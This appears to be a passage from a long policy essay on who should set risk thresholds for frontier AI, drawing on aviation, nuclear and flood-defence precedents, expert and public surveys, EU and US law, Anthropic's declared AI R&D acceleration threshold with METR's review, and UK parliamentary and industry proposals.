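An authority without the data for such a calculation could copy a threshold from another industry. The number already has some legitimacy, and a company that objects has to explain why its product should be allowed to be more dangerous than an aircraft or a reactor. But a number such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour makes sense only with its unit. If people have a billion conversations with a chatbot every day, one catastrophic failure per billion conversations means an average of one a day.

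The number of people exposed matters too. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of a car with a fault that kills about 1 in 100,000 of its users a year. With 1,000 cars on the road, the fault would kill about one person a century. With 10 million, it would kill 100 people a year, which the public might not tolerate, although each driver's risk is the same.

At a workshop at the AI Action Summit, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed borrowing risk thresholds from other industries with AI developers and experts from nuclear power and aviation. In its account of the workshop, the OECD warns against relying too heavily on the comparison ("beware the analogy"), because frontier AI is new and its risks are harder to estimate. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people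 began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good reason to start early, but American regulators then spent years adapting their goals to reactors rather than copying a number.

### What experts want for AI

In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds for advanced AI, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest to other AI researchers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 took part.

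Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54). They supported all three parts of a scheme like Britain's for nuclear power: an upper limit (1.25), a level below which risk is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty to reduce risks between those two levels as far as is reasonably practicable (0.90). They also wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

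The experts supported three methods for choosing the level about equally, with average scores of 0.63 for expert opinion, 0.61 for thresholds from other industries and 0.59 for cost-benefit analysis. Inferring tolerance from everyday behaviour scored −0.02. It is odd that expert opinion ranked first, since choosing the level requires a value judgement. Participants also agreed, at 0.82, that other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI, so their support for borrowing them was qualified.

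The survey has limits. It did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea at all, which may have made them seem more popular than they are. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a location were in the United States or Britain.

The OECD also invited the general public to answer six open questions online between July and October 2024. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. The participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, so they were probably not typical members of the public. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, but one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

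Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed thresholds of their own. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, summarise a white paper that recommends levels at which a risk becomes intolerable unless someone adequately reduces it. The recommendations cover eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
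- model autonomy
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

A single limit on expected deaths would be too narrow because it would miss harms such as discrimination and deception. Newman and colleagues also want thresholds to include a margin of safety for uncertainty, which is sensible because an evaluator may discover a dangerous ability only after the model has passed the threshold. But setting the size of the margin is another decision about how cautious to be, as the EPA has found with its "adequate margin of safety" for air pollution. Newman and colleagues recommend that governments, academics, civil society and others settle such questions through deliberation.

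### How much AI risk would the public accept?

A 2025 survey asked 933 Australians directly about levels of risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

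These answers show that many Australians want caution and would wait for it, but they do not determine a threshold. An official relying on the aviation question might choose a limit of one in many millions, while one relying on the last question might notice that half the sample did not rule out 1%. The answers depend heavily on what the question offers in return, and few people have much practice distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Noetel's factor of 4,000 is also uncertain, because it relies on forecasts of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 that range from 2% to 12%.

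Other polls ask about policy rather than levels of risk. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that most respondents preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no restrictions. A regulator could cite this result as support for having a threshold, but the result would not help the regulator choose one.

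A deliberative panel could do more than a poll, because its members would have time to hear evidence and change their minds. It would probably work better if it began with questions about members' priorities rather than by asking them for a probability. The organisers could ask how long a delay is worthwhile for a given reduction in risk, whether 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and what minimum protection everyone should have. Analysts could then work out a threshold from the answers and describe what it would permit, so that the panel could revise it.

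Such a panel would still depend on the organisers' choice of witnesses and questions, and it could not settle disagreements among forecasters. Some participants in the expert survey also warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute, though that objection is weaker when the questions are about trade-offs. Developers have not always tried even simpler forms of consultation. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, they gave one developer a zero on consultation with the public or regulators about its risk tolerance.

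### Harms without limit

In van Dantzig's formula, the optimal probability of flooding falls towards zero as the damage grows, so if the damage is infinite, no dike is high enough. Van Dantzig recognised that a large enough flood could end the country's national existence, and said that nobody could yet estimate the probability or the loss. He also doubted that an average was a good guide to a risk that society does not face many times. Starr's method fails here too, because it relies on society correcting its errors, which is possible only if society survives them.

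A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between many separate deaths and a small chance of extinction. If everyone in the world had a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death from AI, that could mean 80,000 separate deaths a year or a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that everyone dies. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* discusses whether governments should give disasters extra weight or try to save the most lives. The case for extra weight is much stronger for extinction than for an ordinary disaster, because nobody would be left to recover.

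The Dutch approach to large floods suggests one way to account for the size of a disaster. Under the new Dutch standards, the chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people is about 1 in 100,000 a year. An authority could require a disaster with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare, or a hundred times as rare if it wanted to give large disasters extra weight. For a billion deaths, the ten-times rule gives a limit of 1 in 10 billion a year. No developer could show by testing that it met such a limit. The authority might do better to prohibit certain abilities outright, such as a model copying itself without human approval. Most of the experts in the 2024 survey supported such "red lines".

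### Benefits forgone

A dike mostly keeps water out, so its costs are fairly easy to count. A strict threshold for AI may also delay medicines or cheaper energy, and the people who would have benefited may never know. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that save 50,000 lives a year. 500,000 lives would then be lost in a ten-year delay. If the delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay would save 450,000 lives on average, slightly fewer than the 500,000 lost. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would save 45 million lives on average.

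An authority that asks the public about delay has to say how large a catastrophe it means and what people would give up by waiting. It should also consider whether a narrower restriction would provide most of the safety benefit. For example, a rule that blocked only a model's help with dangerous biology might not delay cheaper energy at all.

### People who have no say

Van Dantzig counted damage inside the polder, which was reasonable because the people who paid for the dike also lived behind it. Behrens and Özcan point out that harm from AI can cross borders. If a country counted only its own losses, and only a twentieth of the harm fell on its residents, the formula's optimal probability would be 20 times too high for the world as a whole. The Australians in Noetel's survey could ask their government to restrict a dangerous model at home, but that would not stop someone abroad from using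 the model to start a pandemic. The experts in the 2024 survey wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14). Until governments agree on a shared threshold, a country could at least count foreign deaths in its own calculation.

Future people cannot vote, and discounting can make their losses count for almost nothing. At 2% a year, 1,000 deaths in 200 years count as much as 19 deaths today. At 5.5%, the rate in the Dutch analysis, they count as about a fiftieth of one death, unless the analyst raises the value of a life as incomes grow. Van Dantzig used an interest rate because he had nothing better, but he found it hard to see why the safety of future generations should depend so heavily on the rate at "a rather haphazardly chosen moment".

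The Dutch individual limit avoids discounting because it applies to each year separately. As long as the law stands, someone who lives behind a dike in 2150 will have the same protection as someone who lives there in 2050. But a limit on each person's risk of death does not count the people who would never be born after a catastrophe. To include them, an authority would have to decide how much their lives matter, and philosophers disagree about that even more than economists do about discount rates.

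## Who sets the thresholds for frontier AI, and who should?

The main laws and commitments on frontier AI in Europe and the United States determine which developers must assess their models and what those developers must disclose, but they do not limit how much risk a model may add. The developers then decide how much risk is acceptable, on behalf of people in every country their models affect.

### What governments have required

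At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, among them Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Home governments could advise on the thresholds "as appropriate", but each company would choose its own. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on proposals about thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit did not produce a shared threshold.

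The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than a set amount of computing, but it does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, under which they write their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria". They must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. They must also leave a margin of safety and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

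The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also seek a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a model would imply that its risk was higher than the AI Office tolerates. Outsiders could then infer a limit that nobody had published, as in the WTO dispute over salmon. But developers would learn the limit only one case at a time, and the public would have had no chance to discuss it beforehand.

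California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

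SB 53 comes closer than the EU's law to fixing a level of risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The legislature therefore specified how severe the harm must be but not how probable, so one developer might think a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 too small to be material, while another might worry about 1 in 100,000.

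A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In the footbridge example, this would mean letting each engineering firm choose its own limit on the chance of a collapse and fining any firm that exceeded it. The penalty makes developers' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had failed to keep risks "acceptable" than that it had failed to keep its safeguards' failure rate below 1 in 2,000, which a single test report could show.

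*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends the general approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence that later policies can use. The report does not treat the law as final, and it calls for California to expand its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

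According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the legislature later removed this ban in amendments agreed with the governor. The ban would have been a public threshold, although courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable.

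Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In October 2026 the White House and AI companies made a Joint Commitment, but two months later Microsoft was still calling for government testing of the most advanced models to become mandatory.

### Anthropic declares its own threshold met

In 2026, Anthropic wrote a threshold, estimated how close it was to that threshold, and declared that it had met it. METR, an outside evaluator, checked part of this work.

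The threshold concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is worrying because AI systems might help build more capable successors faster than people can make sure they are safe. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions that must both hold for the threshold to be met. First, Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

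The choice of what to double matters a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the unredacted version, explains this with a simple model of research. Suppose that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, doubling that progress takes four times as much labour. Because algorithms are only one source of better models, and each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress now takes something like a tenfold increase in labour.

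AI would have reached a threshold based on researchers' output much earlier. In the same model, if AI doubles what researchers get done, algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. A company wanting an early warning might prefer this threshold, although output is harder to measure than benchmark scores. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR considered very loose evidence.

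Anthropic had to revise its position several times during the year. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two.

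According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version would have known that the company was below its threshold, but not that it might be within a few per cent of it.

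METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to test Anthropic's unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

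The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The difference might mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

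The estimate and the threshold also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR noted that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the average, an acceleration of 1.9 would be only about 1.6 relative to it (1.9/1.2), and Anthropic would be well below its threshold.

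The requirement that AI be the cause can also be interpreted in different ways. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase would be 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.7. Someone has to decide whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote the policy and decides how to interpret it.

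Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

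METR also assessed the August report's conclusions about automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR published both documents on 5 November. That week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

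On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A document about its newest model, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document covers a single model and the announcement concerns where the company expects its research to go.

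| Task | Who did it | Part played by anyone outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threshold | Anthropic | No public body had to approve it |
| Estimating the acceleration | Anthropic, then METR | METR chose its own methods but depended on Anthropic's records |
| Checking Anthropic's conclusions | METR | Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see |
| Declaring the threshold met | Anthropic | None required |
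| Deciding what to do about it | Anthropic | None required by the threshold itself |

The verifier was more independent here than in the certification of the 737 MAX. METR reached its own conclusions, disagreed with Anthropic in public and took no payment for the work, although the company supplied free access to its models. METR was less independent in that it could not compel Anthropic to provide anything, and a company that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it needs good relations with most of the companies it might have to criticise.

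Anthropic had mixed incentives when it declared the threshold met. It was admitting to a serious danger, but it was also telling investors that its research was speeding up. A developer may therefore be tempted to exaggerate its progress in one document and understate the risk in another. This is one reason to have someone else decide whether a threshold has been met, even when a company seems to be acting responsibly.

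Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from everyone. Nuclear and aviation regulators routinely see trade secrets they do not publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but suggests that Congress demand the full version.

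### What British MPs want

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, writes in *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons, 18 November 2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It says research institutions and universities should inform those decisions. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

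Several other gaps concern the evaluator and the verifier. Britain's AISI tests models only because developers let it. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or be able to act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants legal powers to obtain access and halt a release, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and a regulator separate from AISI.

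One practical reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI is that developers might show AISI less and argue with it more if it could also ban a model. But the Red Book found that assessors and regulators coordinate poorly when they work in different institutions, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows the danger of a regulator understanding too little of what it approves. A separate British regulator would need a legal right to AISI's results and enough experts of its own to question them.

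The committee also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would not replace a threshold. British nuclear regulation combines a similar duty with a published limit. Without a published limit, regulators and courts would decide how much prevention was enough only after harm had occurred, when some of it might be irreversible.

The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, so its reply should come by mid-January 2027. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had written to the committee's chair in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to anything. The government also faces pressure from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called in September for a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human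 rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

Even a determined British government would have limited reach. The Commons committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could ban companies from selling a model to British customers, but it could not stop them from developing it in California, and it could do very little about a model that anyone can download. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

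### Proposals for testing and auditing

Microsoft now supports compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also proposes that governments set standards for safety and robustness and gradually tighten limits on AI research that runs without human direction. Microsoft wants governments to draw on industry's expertise from the start but keep authority over the requirements and over "consequential decisions". It wants laws that would authorise stronger measures in advance, from extra testing to restrictions on computing power.

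Microsoft's proposal would have a public authority set the thresholds, at least for the most dangerous capabilities, which is a notable request from a developer. Microsoft has interests on several sides, since it builds its own models and sells computing power to other developers. Its summary leaves open how much risk a government should tolerate after the tests, so a law could adopt the whole proposal and still leave officials to decide each case without a published limit.

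In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for frontier AI auditing that focuses on who verifies developers' safety claims. Outside auditors with secure access to confidential information would check these claims and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking meant to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditors.

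Audits like these would have helped with the February and August reports, where the dispute was about whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claims. But if a company wrote the standard it was audited against, a clean audit would show that it had met that standard, not that the public would accept the remaining risk. People would learn much more from an audit against a public limit, so auditing and public thresholds are complementary.

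### Comparing the candidates

The table compares six possible threshold-setters.

| Candidate | Legitimacy | Expertise | Speed | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, because the people at risk cannot replace it | Knows its own models best | Days to months | Earns money from releasing models |
| Standards body | Weak until a public authority adopts its standard | Strong, but much of it comes from industry | Usually years | Members may work for companies the standard covers |
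| Testing institute | Indirect, through the government that funds it | Strong on testing | Weeks to months | Needs developers' goodwill if access is voluntary |
| Regulator | Good if a law defines its task | Depends on its staff and its access to evidence | Months to years | May grow too close to the industry |
| Legislature | Strongest, but only within its own country | Limited | Usually years | Lobbying, and the wish to attract AI companies |
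| International body | Indirect, through member governments | Can draw on many countries | Probably slowest | Members may protect their own companies |

Expertise matters less than it may seem to in deciding who should set the thresholds. AISI or a developer may know better than any minister how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but still have no better claim than anyone else to decide what likelihood is acceptable. Whoever sets the threshold does need to understand what it would permit, but experts can explain that.

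A more serious difficulty is that public bodies are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. American nuclear regulators adopted their safety goals seven years after Three Mile Island. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and if models are improving twice as fast as before, they progressed as much in that time as they used to in 22 weeks.

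But some parts of a threshold can change more slowly. The number of deaths a society will tolerate does not depend on the latest models, though the test score that corresponds to that number may. A legislature could therefore decide which harms to limit and how strictly, and a regulator could translate those limits into capability thresholds and update the thresholds as tests improve. The NRC's health goals and its target for core damage are related in this way. The main risk is that the thresholds don't match the limits, as in the NRC's failed attempt to define a large release, so the regulator would have to publish the reasoning that connects them.

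Legislators can also act faster than the years in the table suggest. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced an inquiry that had begun on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. The committee reported five weeks later. A report is much easier to produce than a law, but this one shows that politicians can at least identify the decisions they need to make while they still matter.

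None of the candidates is free of conflicts of interest, partly because few people understand frontier AI and many of them move between companies, governments and research groups. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. A public body therefore cannot assume that its experts are independent just because they do not currently work for a developer, though these moves do not show that anyone's conclusions were biased.

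The same problem has come up at ARIA, the British agency that funds research on how people can collectively choose safety specifications. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to object that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was to keep that position while taking a senior role at Anthropic (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. A body that sets thresholds would need stricter rules than a research funder, because a small change in a threshold could be worth billions to a developer.

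Standards bodies could do much of the technical work, such as defining how to count attempts in a test or how to report uncertainty. A regulator could adopt these methods without letting those bodies choose the risk threshold. This would avoid the problem with building codes, where a legislature that adopts the method usually adopts the safety level as well.

An international body would be best placed to deal with harm that crosses borders, but governments would find it hard to agree on a risk threshold. An easier first step could be to follow the Eurocodes, which share methods but leave the safety level to each country. Microsoft similarly proposes that governments align their AI tests and standards of evidence, and recognise one another's assessments where the methods are equivalent. Japan could then use the results of a British test, even if it tolerated less risk than Britain. This would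 not protect Japan from a model released under a looser limit elsewhere, so countries would still need a common maximum risk for the most severe harms.

### The case for leaving thresholds with developers for now

The best argument for leaving thresholds with developers is that nobody yet knows enough to set good public ones. The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. Developers can also replace a useless test within weeks, while public thresholds are hard to change once companies and officials have built procedures around them. If a government had fixed a capability threshold in 2024 using the best tests of the time, it might now depend on tests that models saturated long ago.

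Developers may also take more responsibility for a limit they have written themselves. Like the old design rules that safety cases replaced, an official threshold might give them little reason to look for other dangers, particularly if they could cite their compliance as a defense in court after an accident. And a government might set a lax limit to attract investment, or a strict one to hurt a company it disliked. Meanwhile, governments can use laws like SB 53 to collect the incident reports and risk assessments needed to set a sensible threshold.

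These arguments are strongest for capability thresholds and test methods, which depend on technical knowledge that changes quickly, and weaker for the acceptable level of risk. A government can decide how large an increase in the chance of 1,000 deaths it would accept without knowing which test best predicts a cyberattack. That decision may be difficult, but better benchmarks will not settle it. The NRC adopted its safety goals despite similar uncertainty.

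Waiting for better evidence also leaves each developer's own limit in force, whether or not the developer has written it down. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to that limit and usually cannot find out what it is. If the evidence is too uncertain for a public authority to choose a limit, it is hard to see why a company with a financial interest should choose one in the meantime.

Competition further weakens the case for letting developers set thresholds, since each company's limit depends partly on its least careful rival. Developers know this, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies individually adopt "common limits" and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained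 to carry out tasks.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea on the company's behalf and publishes its loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss doesn't reflect later training, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they write code or plan an attack. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models more dangerous.

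Limits shared by AI companies would be better than separate ones, since each company would have less to fear from its competitors, and they could come into force quickly. But they would bind only the companies that joined, and those companies could agree to loosen them. The companies would also be setting the pace of a technology that affects everyone, and agreements among competitors to hold back products can break competition law. A regulator could adopt the same limits, apply them to every developer and answer to a legislature for the result. Amodei likewise writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

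One compromise would let developers' thresholds stand until a date fixed in law. Until then, developers would have to state their thresholds as a probability and a severity wherever they could, and give the regulator the evidence behind them, including anything they redacted for the public. After that date, the regulator's provisional limits would apply, but a developer could ask for a different capability threshold if it showed that the risk would stay within the same limit. Developers would have a reason to help produce the evidence, because without it the regulator would probably choose a more cautious number.
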